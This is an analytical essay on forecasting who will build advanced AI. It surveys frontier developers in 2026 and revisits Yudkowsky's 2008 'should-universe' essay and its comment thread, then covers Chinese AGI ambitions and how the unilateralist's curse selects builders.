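# Forecasting who will build advanced AI from researchers' actual motives and backgrounds

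## What is being forecast and who the candidates are

Forecasting who will build advanced AI means estimating which organisations will first develop it and which people will direct and do the work. Forecasters usually take "advanced AI" to mean either transformative AI, whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.

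Forecasters can start from the people actually in the field and reason forward from what drives them, or they can ask what sort of person ought to run such a project and then look for people like that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticised the second approach in a 2008 essay. The first approach uses four terms. A motive is what a person wants from the work, such as discovery, status, money, safety or control. An incentive is the reward or penalty that a position attaches to an act, whoever holds the position. A chief executive who must raise money by spring has a reason to announce progress, even if she cares nothing for money. A selection effect is a difference between a group and the population it came from, caused by how the group's members got in. The staff of an AI company are the people who applied, passed the interviews and stayed, so a survey of AI researchers in general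 may describe them badly. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in comparable cases, such as how often the company leading a technology race still leads two years later.

### Who, when and how

Who will build advanced AI, when, and by which technical route are separate questions, but their answers depend on each other. If advanced AI arrives next year, one of the handful of companies now in front will almost certainly have built it, but if it arrives in 2045, the builder may not exist yet. A route that needs ever more computing power favours whoever can pay for it, while one that depends on a new idea gives a small group a chance.

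A careful forecaster therefore multiplies the chance that the system arrives in each period by the chance that a given company would get there first in that period, then adds up the products. In a made-up example, the system has a 40% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 60% chance of arriving later. Company X would be first 30% of the time in the earlier case and 10% of the time in the later one, so its overall chance is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 18%. Two people who agree on X's chances in each period can still reach different totals if they disagree about when the system will arrive.

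METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks examining research at the AI company Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If AI speeds up its own maker's research, a leading company may extend its lead, and the current ranking of companies would matter more to the forecast. But METR looked only at Anthropic, so its findings don't show whether Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals.

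Who builds advanced AI matters for safety because the builder decides how much to test and whether to stop. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and SpaceXAI (formerly Elon Musk's xAI) supported him. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump did not. A voluntary slowdown would help a good deal if the builder is one of the companies that back it, but hardly at all otherwise.

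Regulators need to know whom to write rules for and whom to ask for information. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that most of what the public knows about the technology and its risks comes from the AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. When companies police themselves, their character provides some of the restraint that law otherwise would.

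Whoever builds advanced AI also decides who else gets power from it, and this already happens on a small scale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work have to apply to Anthropic, which decides whom to accept. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it run, permanently gives up that choice.

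### Researcher, team, company, funder or state

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the obvious answer to who built it is the company. Someone interested in ideas might name a team within OpenAI, or a few researchers whose methods made the model possible and who could work for a rival next year. Someone interested in money might name the investors. Someone interested in hardware might name Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Astra's training ran on more than 100,000 units of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell hardware, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). A forecaster who had picked Nvidia as the supplier would have been right, but still would not have known which of Nvidia's customers would build the model.

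Governments are also candidates, even where they write no code, because a government that can take a model off the market has some of the control people have in mind when they ask who will build advanced AI. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models have a history of withdrawals under government directives.

These answers can all be true at once, so the probabilities for a company, its chip supplier and its government need not add up to any particular total. But the probabilities that rival companies will be first should add up to one, after including some probability for a company nobody has thought of and for nobody succeeding. A larger unit is always at least as likely as any smaller unit inside it, so "an American company" cannot be less probable than "OpenAI". This tends to make forecasts about countries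 look more impressive than they should, compared with forecasts about teams.

The company is usually the most convenient unit to forecast, since companies hire, raise money and decide what to release. But motives belong to people, so anyone who forecasts from motives has to infer what a company will do from what the people in it want. That inference can be wrong, because a company's incentives may lead it to do things that few of its staff wanted.

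### What counts as having built it

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). Whether he was right depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials that Astra meets this standard, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Astra did improve on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 72.6% against 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. It also scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. These results don't show whether Astra beats people at most paid work. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks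 from real occupations, would come closer to showing this, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

The number that people argued about came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. It puts an AI agent into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and even the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on launch day, gives the model two scores because it was tested with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the model each turn and governs what it can remember. With the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between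 requests and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000 and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra's result is good evidence about efficiency, at least in these games, but much weaker evidence about whether it can acquire any skill a human can. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that ARC Prize does not treat a near-perfect score as proof of AGI because its puzzles, unlike the world, are closed and deterministic.

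The same dispute over which score to trust arose in July over GPT-5.6 Sol, and that time it changed which company came out ahead. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings from its own API and got 38.3%.

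François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. This rule seems sensible. A business that uses an AI system gets the model and the software around it together, so a forecast about effects on society should count both, though a forecast about which laboratory has the best underlying model perhaps shouldn't.

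Huang declared on 6 September that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, replied the same day that Huang had given no definition and too little evidence. Diario TI reports that Marcus estimated Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Huang sells the hardware, so he has an incentive to make the announcement, whatever his motive. That incentive is a reason to ask him for a definition, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. Transformative AI, by contrast, is judged by its effects on society, which nobody can check in the week of a launch.

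Forecasting is also difficult because companies build systems they do not release. OpenAI abandoned its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic that had finished training between July and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions leave outsiders comparing products when they would like to compare laboratories. If the builder is defined as whoever first *develops* the system, the public could learn who it was months late.

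Anyone forecasting who will build advanced AI therefore has to specify the threshold, who will judge whether it has been met, and whether an unreleased system counts. The choice of threshold can affect the answer even when everyone agrees on who is ahead today. If Astra qualifies, the answer is already OpenAI, but if the threshold is a much more capable system, another developer could take the lead before one is built.

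### The frontier developers at the end of 2026

A frontier developer is an organisation whose models are at or near the best available at the time. This definition is based on results. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues used stated goals when they asked experts in 2023 what "AGI labs" should do. They chiefly meant OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which say they aim to build AGI, but had to add Microsoft and Meta, which did similar research. A definition based on results avoids such additions. It also gives a much shorter list than counting everyone who is trying to build AGI, such as the 72 projects in GCRI's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*.

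However, it does not give a single ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability into an Intelligence Index. On Arena, a website, users vote between answers from anonymous models. The table shows the best result for each of four developers. The Arena figures come from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site.

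| Developer | Intelligence Index, 27 October | Arena overall, 23–29 November | Arena front-end coding, 23–29 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58 | 5th (1507) | 1st (1822) |
| OpenAI | 57 | outside the top ten | 6th (1764) |
| Google | 50 | 1st (1527) | 4th (1769) |
| Moonshot AI | 46 | 22nd (1488) | 17th (1683) |

Arena measures what users like rather than what a model can do, and small gaps in its scores fall within the margin of error. The Intelligence Index is probably a better guide to who might build AGI. But a company that ranks first on one list and third on another is plainly a candidate.

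The three leading American developers all released new models in November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the 9th. Google followed with Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th, Hydrogen on the 12th and Neon on the 18th, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on the 17th, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place on the Intelligence Index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Such rankings change quickly because new models come out so often. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), from the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, lists twelve models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November.

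Meta and xAI are harder to place. Meta's Muse Wonder ranked fourth on Arena's overall list in late November, with the same score as Gemini 4 Neon, so by that measure Meta is at or near the frontier. xAI's Grok 4.7 entered the front-end coding list that week in 29th place, which is a weak result, but the list covers only one kind of task.

Moonshot AI is the strongest Chinese candidate on the Intelligence Index. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in October, and Moonshot has since released the weights. Among models whose weights were already public then, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tied for the highest score, at 32. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November but kept its weights closed, so not all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Qwen4-Max came ninth for front-end coding, just behind OpenAI's models. Tencent and Xiaomi also have models on Arena's lists. The main European candidate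 is France's Mistral, which released the weights of Mistral Large 4 at about the same time as Moonshot released Kimi's.

Sources disagree about how far open-weight developers trail the leader. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* describes a narrowing gap and cites a financial research benchmark on which Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra. But when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October, the leader's margin over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Part of that increase comes from the change of tests, but 60% of the new index rests on private test sets or held-out answers, which developers cannot easily train on. The index also covers nine evaluations, while PYMNTS cites one financial benchmark. The wider gap is therefore more believable, and it makes an open-weight developer unlikely to build AGI first if AGI comes soon.

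The evidence about which of these candidates will build advanced AI first includes arguments about how builders differ from other researchers, records of what founders said and did, surveys, interviews, and career histories. Earlier forecasts of who would build AI, and the history of who built nuclear weapons, help show how much to rely on such evidence.

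## The error of predicting builders from how they ought to be

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Above-Average AI Scientists*, criticises a mistake that he had been making himself. At one of the first conferences on AGI, he met a creationist who headed a funded research project at a major corporation, with AGI as its declared goal. Yudkowsky learned of the man's creationism over lunch, after making a remark about evolutionary psychology. The man had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, many more years of experience and a great deal of computing power. Like nearly everyone in the field, he was writing code without first looking for a theory precise enough to keep a self-improving system stable.

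Yudkowsky thought this disqualified the man. He argued that someone who can't explain mental events in terms of non-mental parts is unlikely to understand thinking well enough to build something that thinks. But the man had the job and the budget. Nobody has to pass a test before starting an AGI project, and Yudkowsky writes that he only really grasped this at that lunch.

### Describing people by what they lack

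Yudkowsky calls the mistake "living in the should-universe". The should-universe is the imagined world where everything works as common sense says it ought to. He had in mind a subtler mistake than plain wishful thinking, in which people admit that the real world falls short but then describe it as the should-universe plus a "diff". Programmers use that word for a list of the changes between two versions of a file.

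In the should-universe, the enormous consequences of success motivate everyone who studies AGI. Yudkowsky had noticed well before the lunch that most people with AGI projects weren't like this, and didn't even seem to hold it as an ideal. He treated this as one more difference between the should-universe and the real one, and only gave up listing such differences after he met the creationist.

A forecaster with an accurate list of what a person lacks still won't know what that person will do next. The man didn't accept evolution, had no theory of stable self-improvement and wasn't awed by the stakes, but none of that motivated his work. "Real people are not formed of absences," as Yudkowsky puts it. On Yudkowsky's account, such a person is moved by the thought that a little voice in a box that answers questions would be cool to make, and by the belief that he knows how to make it. Most scientists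 also think that a colleague's religion has nothing to do with his research, so nobody around him would have pointed out a conflict. Given those causes, it's no surprise that he carried on. His creationism seems anomalous only to someone who expected the importance of the job to keep unsuitable people out of it.

Yudkowsky illustrates a better approach with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who at age 12 tried to write an AI in BASIC, a beginner's programming language. The program was supposed to learn from experience, pass for human in conversation and obey Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Aaronson wrote a nice user interface and a tokenizer, which splits text into units, but got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question. He thought it would be cool to make an AI and didn't quite see why it was hard. It would be silly to describe him instead by listing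 how he differed from an ideal AGI researcher. Yudkowsky uses the term "forward-extrapolation mode" for explanations that start with what formed a person and reason forward to what he does.

Aaronson then corrected the story in the comments. Even at 12, he hadn't really expected to succeed. He wanted to see how far he could get, and he thought that what he learned had probably been worth a day's work. So Yudkowsky had the motive partly wrong in his own example. Either motive could explain the boy's program, but they lead to different forecasts. A boy who believes he is about to succeed may give years to the project, while one who is trying his luck stops after a day. Forward extrapolation is limited by what the forecaster knows about the causes, and Yudkowsky was working from a short anecdote.

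His answer to Aaronson was that people who set out to accomplish something shouldn't switch to "I'll learn something even if I fail" when failure looms. That may be good advice, but it was an odd reply given his thesis, because Aaronson had been describing how he actually worked.

Yudkowsky also applied forward extrapolation to the whole field. In the early days AGI drew people like John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, because no one yet knew that the problem was hard. By 2008 the most capable people knew it was. Someone like Peter Norvig, Google's research director, understood what he could and couldn't do, and succeeded in mainstream AI. That left AGI to people who had not understood the difficulty, even though one might expect such an important problem to draw the best minds. Yudkowsky rated the average attendee of an AGI conference a step above the average attendee of a mainstream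 AI conference, but below the top names in mainstream AI. If he was right, a selection effect, requiring no bad intentions from anyone, had kept the strongest researchers out of AGI.

### Mirror-imaging, vicarious problem-solving and the moralistic fallacy

The should-universe is easy to confuse with some better-known ideas, and the confusion matters because the remedies differ.

Mirror-imaging comes closest. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, defines it as filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as one's own side would in the same circumstances. The book collects articles that Heuer wrote for the CIA's own analysts between 1978 and 1986, with some updating. One of his examples dates from 1977, when American intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least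 about the country, tended to dismiss the evidence because South Africa had no enemy against whom it could use such a weapon effectively. They were judging South Africa's interests as an American would. (Heuer finds the same habit behind the failure to predict India's nuclear tests.)

A mirror-imaging forecaster takes himself as the model for other people, whereas a forecaster in the should-universe uses an ideal that he may think he falls short of too. Yudkowsky thought he did, since he describes himself as a departure from what an Eliezer Yudkowsky should be. Local knowledge corrects mirror-imaging fairly well, but it helped much less with the error made by Yudkowsky, who had met plenty of AGI researchers and kept measuring them against the ideal.

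Thomas Schelling, an economist and game theorist, recommended a method he called vicarious problem-solving. The analyst imagines being in another person's position and works out what that person would decide, given that person's own aims, values and constraints. Zeckhauser, recalling Schelling's lessons, describes it as reflecting hard and putting yourself in another's shoes. It differs from mirror-imaging because the analyst adopts the other person's values instead of keeping his own. It is close to forward extrapolation, except that Schelling assumes people act purposefully and notice their opportunities. Forward extrapolation leaves room for opinions picked up from friends and for blunders, such as the creationist's failure, if Yudkowsky was right about him, to notice the main difficulty of his own project. This makes it more realistic than Schelling's method but also harder to use, because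 the analyst has to consider the many ways a person might pursue an aim badly, when there is usually one best way to pursue it.

The moralistic fallacy is cruder than the error Yudkowsky describes. Logically Fallacious' *Moralistic Fallacy* gives its form as "X ought to be. Therefore, X is." In *The moralistic fallacy* (*Nature*, 1978), Bernard Davis of Harvard Medical School discussed whether moral objections should block scientific inquiry. Someone who commits the fallacy would conclude that the head of an AGI project accepts evolution because he ought to, and would learn otherwise by talking to him over lunch. The same lunch would not correct the error Yudkowsky describes, because the forecaster would accept that the man is a creationist and add that to the list of differences.

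### Objections from the comments

Most of the argument in the comments on the essay was about how well Yudkowsky could judge ability. A commenter who signed himself "Ben G" wrote that he didn't particularly trust Yudkowsky to assess people who think very differently from him. He argued that human intelligence comes in different kinds, and that AGI is so poorly understood that it's hard to say which kind is needed to build it. He was very probably Ben Goertzel, whom *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) introduces as the founder of the AGI conference series. If so, Yudkowsky had just described Goertzel's conference guests as ordinary. That gave Goertzel a reason to take offence, but he also probably knew those guests much better than Yudkowsky did.

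Robin Hanson, an economist, had raised a sharper problem the day before. If famous people strike you as brilliant when you meet them, that may only show that you judge brilliance by the same cues as the people who made them famous. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a strong objection, but replied that some cues are hard to fake, because when he talked mathematics with the researchers Steve Omohundro and Sebastian Thrun, the mathematics was real. He had also met socially awkward people who were good at mathematics, and he didn't rate them low. He claimed only to make rough distinctions, and thought his judgment was good enough for those until someone offered a better standard. Ignoring a noisy observation means falling back on a prior, an estimate made before seeing the evidence, and he asked what that prior should be. If he assumed that everyone at the conference was an average scientist, he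 would be rating them lower than he already did.

This is a reasonable defence of using the evidence one has, but it doesn't justify much confidence, because Yudkowsky had no independent ratings of the same people to compare with his own.

Other commenters listed able people with strange beliefs. Kary Mullis won a Nobel Prize for developing the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, but he denied that HIV causes AIDS. One commenter added Thomas Bayes, Robert Aumann, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who had major insights into philosophy and the theory of rationality despite holding what were, in his view, irrational religious beliefs. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* puts Yudkowsky himself on such a list, next to Francis Collins, a geneticist and former director of the National Institutes of Health who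 believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

Earlier in the thread, Yudkowsky had addressed those who thought such judgments too subtle to make. He asked whether a creationist could have the knowledge and intelligence to build a mind from scratch, reliably and alone. Ben G strongly agreed that one could, writing that understanding the mind is separate from beliefs about the origin of the universe. Creationists may have lower IQs on average, but he thought the relationship too weak to settle an individual case when better information is available.

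The list of eccentric geniuses proves less than it seems to, because it leaves out the people with strange beliefs who achieved nothing. But Yudkowsky's challenge also assumes a lone builder who understands minds. The companies now at the frontier got there by training very large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, without a precise theory of thinking, and a person's views on human origins matter less for that kind of work. Yudkowsky thought a builder *ought* to have a theory first, because an AI built without one would be unsafe. He seems to have gone from this to believing that no individual without a theory would get far, although he allowed that a whole field might stumble on AGI by trial and error.

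So the forecast was again based partly on the ideal, and there are other signs of this in the essay. Yudkowsky complains that most people who want to solve AGI don't "speak fluent Bayesian", meaning they aren't at ease reasoning with probabilities, which describes them by what they lack. When another commenter ranked creationists by "level", Ben G asked whether that meant IQ, accomplishments or agreement with the commenter's own belief system. Yudkowsky partly sees the problem, since after several paragraphs on what creationists and spiritual people fail to understand, he stops to admit that this is still should-universe thinking.

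He could have defended the rankings, however. The chance that a person builds AGI is the chance that he tries multiplied by the chance that he succeeds if he tries. Whether he tries depends on his motives and circumstances, and his distance from an ideal explains nothing about that. But it makes sense to compare him with a standard when estimating whether he would succeed, as long as the standard contains only what the task requires and not what the forecaster happens to admire. The creationist was already trying, so only his chance of success was in doubt, and a theory of should-universes doesn't provide an estimate of that.

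Some commenters discussed whom they would want in charge instead of forecasting who would be. One commenter, Phil, had once made a mental list of futurists he could imagine trusting with godlike power. He put Anders Sandberg and Sasha Chislenko at the top for their intelligence, modesty and sense of humour, and marked Yudkowsky down for overconfidence. These are sensible criteria for deciding whom to trust, but the list would have been useless as a forecast, since neither Sandberg nor Chislenko has led a frontier developer.

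### When the ideal does predict well

Sometimes people do behave roughly as an ideal model says they should. *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (Schelling, 1978) gives the example of people trying to get out of a burning building, who really do want to escape and aren't merely acting as if they did. An analyst who works out the quickest exit will predict most of them fairly well, because everyone has the same aim and the problem is simple. The prediction gets worse as the problem gets harder. Herbert Simon, who developed the idea of bounded rationality, pointed out that people often face decisions too complicated for them to solve instantly and optimally, and choosing a research programme for AGI is surely one of those.

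Schelling even recommended something that looks like Yudkowsky's should-universe plus a list of differences. Penn Today's *Let's be rational—or not* (2005) reports a lecture in which he said, "We can't do without rational choice", and then urged his audience to study departures from it, including phobias, temptation and superstition. Each of these causes behavior, so an analyst who knows that a man is afraid of flying can predict that he'll take the train. Knowing only that someone "isn't awed by the stakes" doesn't support a similar prediction. A list of differences can therefore work when its items push people in a known direction.

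An ideal can also shape how people behave if they learn it. Buchter, in *Promoting social norms*, argues that microeconomics textbooks present self-interested rationality as both a plausible description of people and a desirable way to behave, and that students may then adopt it as a social norm. Institutions can also enforce an ideal. A patient who assumes that her surgeon knows anatomy, because surgeons ought to, will nearly always be right, since a medical school and a licensing board have turned away the people who don't. The same kind of assumption failed at Yudkowsky's lunch table because there was no such board for AGI.

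It still has none, but not just anyone can start a serious project now. A company needs investors, scarce chips and staff its rivals also want to hire, and it will lose all of them if its models are bad. A forecaster can therefore assume much more safely than in 2008 that the people running a frontier developer are competent. Investors have much less reason to test whether those people are cautious, so anyone who predicts caution because the stakes demand it is still forecasting from how builders ought to behave.

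### How the essay's own claims turned out

Anyone who scores a 2008 essay in 2026 has the unfair advantage of knowing what happened. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* explains that critics who know the outcome tend to exaggerate how well they would have judged the matter themselves, and to understate how hard it was to judge beforehand.

Yudkowsky claimed that AGI at the time attracted people who misjudged its difficulty, and this is probably true of the typical person in the field. Some projects were promising general intelligence within five years (one commenter cited the company A2I2), and five years later nobody had delivered it. But Yudkowsky's evidence came from a handful of conferences and some websites, and a forecast of who will build AGI doesn't depend much on the typical person in the field.

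Shane Legg, who belonged to the community Yudkowsky was describing, shows why. Around 2000 he worked for Goertzel's company Webmind, and he later suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel as a book title. He completed a doctorate on machine superintelligence in 2008, the year of the essay. Two years later he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014. He does not seem to have thought the problem was easy, either. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that his probability distribution for human-level AI had its mean at 2028, much later than the five-year promises implied.

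Yudkowsky can reply that he allowed for exceptions. He named Omohundro as one, and he told readers to make an exception for anyone concerned with AGI who was fluent in probability, which Legg evidently was. His claim may then hold for the average researcher, but it is much less useful for forecasting. A forecaster who had read the essay and ruled out the AGI community would have missed a founder of one of today's leading laboratories, because the builder is likely to be an exception in whatever group he comes from. Legg is only one case, and he comes to mind because he succeeded. He also needed Hassabis, investors and eventually Google's computers. But a rule about whom to ignore fails if even one of the people it excludes succeeds.

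Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't panic when yet another project promised general intelligence in five years, and he was right not to. He thought the danger lay in the "mob" of researchers, who could learn from one another's partial successes and accumulate tricks. The risk adds up even if nobody shares anything. If 100 projects each have an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, although no single project looks worth worrying about. Sharing also speeds up progress. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Researchers who are individually harmless can therefore produce a harmful result together. Schelling makes the related point that how well each person adapts to his surroundings is a different matter from how satisfactory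 the surroundings are that people create together.

Yudkowsky didn't foresee how large a few AGI projects would become. A handful of companies now make the most advanced models, and one project on the scale of GPT-6 Astra can be alarming on its own. His advice not to worry about individual projects was good for the AGI projects of 2008, but it no longer holds.

Yudkowsky did say that the date might come forward if a breakthrough filled the field with people of Norvig's ability. In that case, he wrote, one couldn't necessarily judge how well future researchers would understand AI safety from how badly present ones did. Something like this happened. In 2012 a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and strong researchers poured into the area. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to build that network, co-founded OpenAI three years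 later. Yudkowsky deserves credit for naming the condition under which his description would stop applying, but he didn't predict that it would be met, since he gave neither a probability nor a date.

One commenter, whom others in the thread called James, arguably did better. He suspected that AGI would come from small, continuous improvements in services such as Google search, and that Google wouldn't need a precise theory to make them. Another commenter answered that Google's idea seemed to have nothing to do with AGI, and a third said that Google seemed to be making a show of not trying. Google is now one of the leading developers. James wasn't entirely right, because Google got there partly by buying DeepMind, whose founders had wanted AGI from the start. But he reasoned from Google's incentive to make its software understand people a little better, and this led him to a company whose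 research director Yudkowsky had used as his example of someone too sensible to try.

### Do Chinese companies and the Chinese state want AGI?

The same errors are easy to make today about China. An American who thinks AGI will decide the century may conclude that Beijing must be racing for it, since any government that understood the stakes would be. One who thinks AGI is hype may conclude that China's leaders are too practical to chase it. Both have used their own opinion of AGI in place of evidence about China. Heuer says analysts have to judge by how the other country sees its interests, and that if they can't find this out, mirror-imaging may be the only alternative but deserves little confidence. There is quite a lot of evidence about how China sees its interests in AGI.

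Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and the hedge fund that pays for it. In interviews with the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 and 2024, he said that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, that it might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes, and that he was doing the research more out of curiosity than for profit. He gave these interviews in Chinese, before DeepSeek was famous abroad, so he probably wasn't tailoring his answers to foreigners, though he may have tailored them a little to appeal to recruits.

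Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was the company's first aim in AI. That September he described AGI as only a stage on the way to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. Wu wanted his listeners' money and business, so his words alone are weaker evidence than Liang's. Alibaba also committed 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is a lot of money, but a cloud company would want data centres anyway to rent them out, so the spending is about equally consistent with an ordinary business plan and with the pursuit of AGI.

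The state's intentions are harder to read. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top bodies, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators render this phrase as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and only the first implies an ambition to match human abilities. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is much more specific, and its targets are for adoption. AI agents and smart devices are to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

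Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Selina Xu concluded from this emphasis on use that China is not very interested in AGI. In *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Out of Touch With the Rest of America*, published in the New York Times in August 2025, they argued that China cares far less about surpassing people than about using existing technology. *Wuhan's AI Development*, published that January by William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a programme to put AI into industry, commerce and public administration in Wuhan, and presents this as a path to AGI because the systems would grow more capable by learning from real-world data. More figures on adoption won't settle the disagreement, because Schmidt and Xu take the spread of AI through the Chinese economy as evidence against AGI ambitions, while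 Hannas and his colleagues take it as evidence for them.

Research spending doesn't settle what Chinese companies' priorities are either, because they can't buy all the chips they want. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that he put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. He said the Americans had far more computing power and could devote much of it to next-generation research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs just to serve customers. A company that spends little on AGI research because it is short of chips may want AGI as much as OpenAI does.

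Most likely, some Chinese companies want AGI, the state mainly wants a stronger economy, and officials haven't yet had to choose between the two. A chip shortage may force them to choose. Schmidt and Xu's view would be hard to maintain if officials took computing power away from factories and hospitals to give one laboratory a far larger training run. Continuing to spread the chips around would be less informative, since Hannas and his colleagues expect that approach to lead to AGI.

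## Why those who build differ from the typical researcher

Most AI researchers will never build AGI, and the few who do won't be a random sample. A builder has to be willing to try, get money, chips and staff, and then keep up with rivals. Some kinds of people are more likely to do all of this than others, so a forecaster can infer something about the builder before knowing who it is.

### Willingness

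In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who all want what is best for the world and could each start the same project alone. Each estimates what the project would be worth to the world and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The project therefore happens if the highest estimate in the group is positive, and the highest estimate is usually too high. Bostrom et al. call this the unilateralist's curse. Auctions have the same problem, because the bidder who most overrates an item is the most likely to buy it.

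Let V be the project's true value, and let each person's estimate be V plus a random error. A person stays out if the error is at most −V, which happens with probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N people stay out with probability F(−V)^N, so at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose V is −1, so the world would be better off without the project, and the errors in people's estimates of V follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Then F(1) is 0.841, and a single person goes ahead with probability 0.16. With five people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.841^5, or 0.58, and with ten it is 0.82. Those who go ahead estimate the project's value at about +0.5 on average, which is too high by 1.5. Nobody in the example is selfish or biased. Estimates are too low as often as too high, but only people who overestimate by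 more than 1 go ahead. If a forecaster asked them about their motives, they would sincerely say that they were doing good.

Builders differ less from everyone else when the project is a good one. When V is +1, 84% of people go ahead, and the average estimate among them is about 1.3, only 0.3 too high. So builders should differ most from typical researchers when most researchers think the project is a bad idea.

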